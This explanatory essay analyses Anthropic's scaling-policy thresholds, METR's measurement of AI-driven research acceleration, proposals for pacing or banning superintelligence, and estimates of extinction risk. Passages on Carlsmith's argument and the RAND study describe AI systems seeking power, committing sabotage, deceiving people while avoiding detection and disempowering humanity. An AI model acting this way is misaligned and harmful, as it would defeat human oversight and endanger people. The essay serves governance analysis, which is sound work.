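Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds, for loss of control, covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has enough access and cunning that it could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. At this threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

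Anthropic has now met another threshold, for automated research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

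Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and a company at the threshold would make that gain in one year.

This takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three years' improvement in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine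 times. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra's model is very simple, and she calls the result very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, a company would reach Anthropic's threshold only after AI had already multiplied its researchers' work several times over.

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise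 the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation is likely while several companies are competing within months of each other and some are less careful than others. Anthropic may still pause at any other time and says it would strongly consider doing so.

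Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This is a reasonable objection to one company promising to stop, but it also supports a law, because a halt that binds every developer doesn't leave the careful ones behind. Anthropic also writes that having third parties oversee all the leading developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations for the industry.

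### METR's measurement

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

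METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

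METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

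The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. If so, the secrecy may be a safety measure, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for the result.

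The range of results is a serious problem for a conditional ban. Suppose a law required a halt once AI progress had doubled. Evaluators who spent eleven weeks inside the company produced a best estimate just under that threshold, with a range that extended far to either side of it. From the same assessment, a company's lawyers could defend a figure of 1.4 and a regulator could defend 2.8. The safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues recommend would help, since a law could require a halt at 1.5 to be reasonably sure of catching a doubling. But such a law would sometimes stop a company whose progress had not doubled.

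### Anthropic meets its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

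Anthropic's position changed across the filings it made with the US securities regulator while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had missed one this way before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

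A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the technical documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already argued on 6 November that the observed acceleration was enough.

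Counting expectations makes sense in a rule meant to prevent harm, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. A company that waited for the scores would act after much of the acceleration had taken place. But forecasts are even harder to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models and the amount and timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic's forecasts were also among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

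Under the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of precautions:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- a complete log of critical AI development, which AI searches for threats from staff and from AI systems themselves
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies
- internal teams better than outside volunteers at finding ways around its safeguards
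- risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews

Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic (2026) had announced in April that it had launched the planned security research projects.

The policy recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Each developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone. A legislator who wanted a conditional ban could adopt the threshold and the recommendations almost unchanged, and add the missing rule that a developer must stop until it meets them.

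### What "rarely reached" means

How often companies would reach a strict top tier depends on where the threshold is set and how fast the technology moves, though supporters often reassure industry that it will be rare. Anthropic first included a threshold for AI research in its policy in October 2024 and declared a later version of it met 25 months later. OpenAI's Critical level is set at five times the 2024 pace of progress, so a company that had only doubled its pace would still be well short of it.

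The case also shows the drawback of a low threshold. METR thought the July models posed little catastrophic risk even though they had plausibly crossed the threshold. A ban triggered there would have stopped work on systems that were not yet dangerous, to stop a process that might soon produce dangerous ones. People who want evidence of danger before a ban may find this too early. A higher threshold would meet their objection but leave less time to act.

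Anthropic's record supports the conclusion that a developer can recognise, roughly and perhaps late, that it has reached a threshold like this one. It does not prove that a conditional ban works or fails, because no ban was attached to the threshold when the company reached it.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators.

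*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of AI-driven research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point.

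The speed limit comes closest to a conditional ban. It would let AI help with research but forbid a fully closed loop, which Narayanan also thinks is a good target for regulation. Someone would still have to decide how much human involvement keeps a loop open, and METR's experience suggests that measuring speed would be contentious too.

Anthropic itself also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), explains that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety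 measures can keep up.

The delay looks much like the fourth step of an if-then commitment. A developer judged its safeguards too weak for the next model and held off training until they improved. But the company chose the standard and when to end the delay, and the reason it gave was the new standard, not the research threshold it had met three weeks earlier. The delay shows that a leading company can stop briefly when it wants to, which weakens the claim that competition makes any halt impossible. It is little evidence of what a company would do if the safeguards took two years.

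Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. They would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Their plan reverses the conditional ban by stopping development first and setting conditions for restarting it.

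### The United Kingdom's approach

The British government helped to spread if-then commitments. At the AI summit it hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The promise was voluntary, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to make any halt depend on what its competitors do.

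Ministers have not turned that promise into law, and they rejected Sobel's superintelligence bill. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

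Burnham's warning is about the same danger as Anthropic's threshold and Amodei's speed limit. The British plan does not yet set a danger threshold or specify what happens when a developer crosses it. Independent checks could supply the test in an if-then rule, but governments would still have to agree on what result would require a developer to stop. It makes sense to start internationally, since a British halt would bind few of the leading developers. However, negotiators could settle for principles that every country can accept because they prohibit nothing specific.

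### Companies judge themselves

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' AI would create the risk anyway.

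Those executives have strong reasons to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. A company that tells investors AI-driven research is the core of its business is a poor judge of whether that research has become too dangerous.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving critics access and letting them publish. It also promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and to protect staff who report breaches.

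Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold is weak evidence against the objection, because even a self-serving company might have admitted this when the consequences were limited. Anthropic took on extra precautions and outside review, some of which it had already begun, and kept the right to go on training. Self-assessment is only really tested when an honest answer would stop the business, and no leading AI company has yet been in that position.

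The objection holds against voluntary policies, but a law could answer it by giving the decision to someone other than the developer. Drug companies run their own trials, and a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. An AI regulator could work the same way if it had the access METR had and Anthropic had no power to redact. It would also need its own experts. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

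### Thresholds can move

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them as its models come close. Critics can cite Anthropic's record, as described in its own changelog. In October 2024 it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not require stronger safeguards, and demoted that threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

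Anthropic then revised the research threshold twice more. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI. Both changes ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. Cotra estimates that researchers' productivity doubles long before the pace of progress does.

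Anthropic had a fair reason to revise the threshold. It said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". People who write a test for something that has never happened will get some of it wrong, and being unable to correct those mistakes is as dangerous as the risk that someone will weaken a good threshold. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the last revision. The removal of the halt in February mattered far more than any rewording of the trigger.

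California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and explain any material change within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The law lets the public see when a company weakens its framework, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

A threshold set by statute would be harder to move, but companies would lobby to raise it as they neared it, and they might succeed. Legislators could reduce that pressure by letting an independent regulator lower the threshold quickly while requiring a legislative vote to raise it. They could also apply the old threshold to any model already in training when the rule changed, so that no developer would gain from changing the rule for a system it was about to finish.

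## How likely extinction is and how far the estimates can be trusted

People who disagree about how likely extinction is can still agree on a conditional ban. The case for an outright ban depends much more on that likelihood, and published estimates of it vary enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by named individuals that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, the latter from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

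People in the field often call such a figure their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines this as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean extinction, while others mean permanent disempowerment or a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. The probabilities of these outcomes can differ widely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that if AI took over, extinction would follow in about one case in four. If he is right, a 10% chance of takeover implies about a 2.5% chance of extinction.

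### Recent surveys

The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. In the May and June 2026 round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

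Panellists answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All six figures are conditional, so none of them is the experts' overall estimate. Combining the two rows by weighting each with the panel's forecast of how fast AI will progress risks repeating an earlier mistake. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics commenting on Forecasting Research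 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that panellists had not been asked for a probability.

The catastrophe in the question is also much less severe than extinction, since it would kill more than 800 million people but could leave over seven billion alive. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before the death toll got that high. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

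*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities, but for catastrophes that can be far less severe than extinction. In a Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

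"Catastrophic" in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk. The study is a reason to take AI risk seriously, but citing it as evidence of a 20% chance of extinction would misrepresent it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest of the recent surveys, which 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024. The survey did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which some readers would count towards the same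 fear as existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. The figure is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't conflict with the higher probabilities in other surveys, because a researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may well worry more about fraud that is already happening.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

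Most claims about what AI researchers think of extinction go back to a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question. The most general version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%.

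The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 people who answered this version ran from 0% to 70%. The 5% figure is therefore the median of widely differing answers and doesn't represent a consensus among AI researchers.

Answers were inconsistent across versions of the question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, but a version that asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI had a median of 10%. That outcome is a subset of the general one, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most natural explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

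Another question asked how likely an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome would be if AI able to outperform humans at every task had already been built. Scher and colleagues cite the finding that 38% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance. That figure is conditional on such AI existing, and the outcome is defined loosely enough that it could include a lasting dictatorship. Elsewhere they write that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of AI causing human extinction. The survey supports a weaker claim, since the usual median was 5% and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the estimated risk is literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

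Critics have mostly attacked the choice of questions and respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that many of the questions presuppose existential risk. Others suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result, but it also makes the 5% slightly harder to treat as expertise, because people who had barely considered the matter gave the same answer as everyone else.

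A more worrying problem is that people's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction from AI. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

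AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 than 5. Grace also points out that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have meant a tiny number. AI researchers may well be harder to sway than the public. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to base a legal rule on the difference between 5% and 1%.

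### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to estimating the risk of extinction itself. It brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats to humanity between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance. For a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI killed more than 10% of people within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively.

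The AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If a similar ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% estimate for a catastrophe under rapid progress would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2%. This figure is rough, because only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

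The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction after it happened. For the long-range questions, they instead paid people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought about other people's reasons, but it rewards agreement even when the group is wrong.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle the disagreement by having 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics. They discussed the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports final median estimates of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Neither group moved much. Since they remained more than a hundredfold apart after hearing each other's best arguments,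 the disagreement can't be mainly due to ignorance of the other side's case.

### Selected groups, individuals and chatbots

Estimates from people who have chosen to think about extinction are higher. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from organisations concerned with existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the 2023 survey question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. This sample is unrepresentative, because people who already think extinction likely are more inclined to attend events about it.

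Individual estimates add little because their conditions differ so much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions two recent ones. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 10% to 25% is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome people could survive.

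Averaging doesn't remove these differences. According to the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, some aggregate forecasts differ from one another by more than a factor of ten.

Kauk put the general version of the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of human researchers. More expensive models tended to produce higher estimates. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgements, since they probably reflect published polls and the developers' choices in training. Treating them as another expert panel would therefore count the human surveys twice.

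### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the reasoning behind his estimate, which surveys leave out. He breaks the danger up to 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his original figures, then the overall probability if each of the first five is ten percentage points lower or higher.

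| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. A version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than a flawed one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
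| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The original result comes from multiplying the column:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

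Few people could say with any confidence whether premise 3 should be 30%, 40% or 50%, yet shifting five of the premises by that much changes the total almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's reviewers differed far more than this, even though, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes, they used the same model. Nate Soares's probability was above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%.

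The calculation does help to locate the disagreement. Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much easier to accept. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the result would be 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The remaining disagreement is over premises 3 to 5, which concern alignment and whether people could contain a system that went wrong. Faster progress doesn't by itself show that these premises are true. The result is also a probability of disempowerment, not extinction, since Carlsmith's sixth premise doesn't require anyone to die.

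### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Yudkowsky argues that this kind of calculation tends to produce answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2% overall, but he won the nomination.

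Silver multiplied correctly, but a candidate who survives the first four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, if premises 1 to 4 have all come true, then developers have failed to align their systems, used them anyway and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. People living in that world might reasonably put premise 5 much higher than 40%. A forecaster in 2021 can easily forget to imagine that world and instead rate the premise by how strange it sounds at the time.

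An estimate built from a list of stages also covers only one route to extinction. Carlsmith's leaves out people deliberately using AI to kill and gradual disempowerment through ordinary competition, so a total for all routes would have to be higher.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is still a valid method in itself. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, which people often overlook when they don't break the story into steps. In the 2023 survey, for example, respondents rated a specific disaster as more probable than the broader category it belonged to. It is sensible to check whether each figure assumes the earlier premises are true, and what the list of steps omits.

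The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the problem from the opposite direction. Their *AI Survival Stories* (2025) starts from a two-premise argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise fails, and there are four ways for that to happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
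- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Each story has its own difficulty. For instance, competition makes a ban hard to agree on, and a detection system has to keep working for as long as dangerous AI could appear. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each chance is 20%, the risk is about 41%.

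Carlsmith's method makes disaster look unlikely unless several things go wrong, whereas the survival method makes disaster the default unless something goes right. The bias also changes direction, because anyone who overlooks a way to survive will overestimate the risk. Neither method shows which default is correct, so someone who gets 5% from one and 40% from the other has mainly learned that their opinion isn't settled.

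The second survival story also shows why these numbers can mislead in an argument about a ban. An ordinary forecast of extinction already includes the chance that governments step in. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect a strict treaty, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure as proof that the treaty is unnecessary. The relevant comparison for legislation is between the risk if governments ban superintelligence and the risk if they don't, but almost none of the surveys included a question about either.

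### How AI could physically kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They drew on published research and RAND's own specialists, and did not estimate the probability of extinction.

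They found that extinction would be very hard to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to cause it. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and smoke. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs.

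A pathogen could come closer to killing everyone. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors by other means. The RAND researchers could not rule that out. They also could not rule out an AI making the whole Earth uninhabitable for people by having factories produce huge quantities of gases that trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide.

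Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection, and keep itself running with no people left to maintain it. These demanding conditions make it unlikely that a careless accident or a single terrorist with a chatbot would kill everyone, even if many people died.

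A superintelligence might meet all four conditions, though, and it might use methods that no RAND specialist has thought of. The study could only examine dangers that people already understand. It should mainly widen the gap between estimates of catastrophe and estimates of extinction, especially for systems not far above human ability. It is much less reassuring about an AI that has already disempowered humanity, since such a system could spend decades bringing about extinction.

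### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to arrive at a probability and concluded that none works for this risk.

Estimates of extinction risk from advanced AI rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, but no species has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no reference class (a set of similar past events) to count from. An astronomer can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth without any past impacts, because the laws of motion are well tested, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI will do. Personal judgement deserves trust when the person has a good record with similar questions, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

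They also doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events, and the way forecasts are scored supports that doubt. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. If an event doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it 1% loses 0.0001 points and one who gave it 0.01% loses practically nothing. The first may have overstated the danger a hundredfold, but it would take thousands of such questions to find out. A superforecaster's excellent record on elections is therefore very little evidence of whether 0.38% is a better figure for extinction than 0.004% or 3%.

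Grace defends the 2023 survey by replying that policy depends on guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. A government deciding whether to let companies continue is judging whether the danger is small enough. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The survey also refuted the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

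Others might challenge the claim that there is no reference class, and it would be more accurate to say that there are too many. If superintelligence is like a more capable species arriving in a new habitat, the risk looks high, because the animals already there often fare badly. Comparing it to earlier inventions that people expected to end the world suggests a low risk, since none of them did, although nobody would have survived to record it if one had. The estimate depends almost entirely on which class is chosen, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies in a slightly different form.

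The objection applies as much to an estimate of 0.01% as to one of 10%, so a legislator can't treat the lack of a reliable number as evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk levels. That is reasonable where such policies exist, but a ban on superintelligence may not be one of them, since whether it would do more good than harm plausibly depends on how large the danger is.

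No method described here can distinguish a 2% risk of extinction from an 8% risk, so a law that applied only when the risk exceeded 5% would be impossible to administer honestly. But the estimates can support a less precise claim, that a large share of the people who know the technology can't rule out a disaster on the scale of extinction. Whether that justifies a ban depends on how much risk a society should accept.

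### Forecasts of AI progress as a track record

Forecasters now have some track record on AI progress, though not on extinction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. Todd also guessed too low, predicting that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of the year. AI had reached 94% by September.

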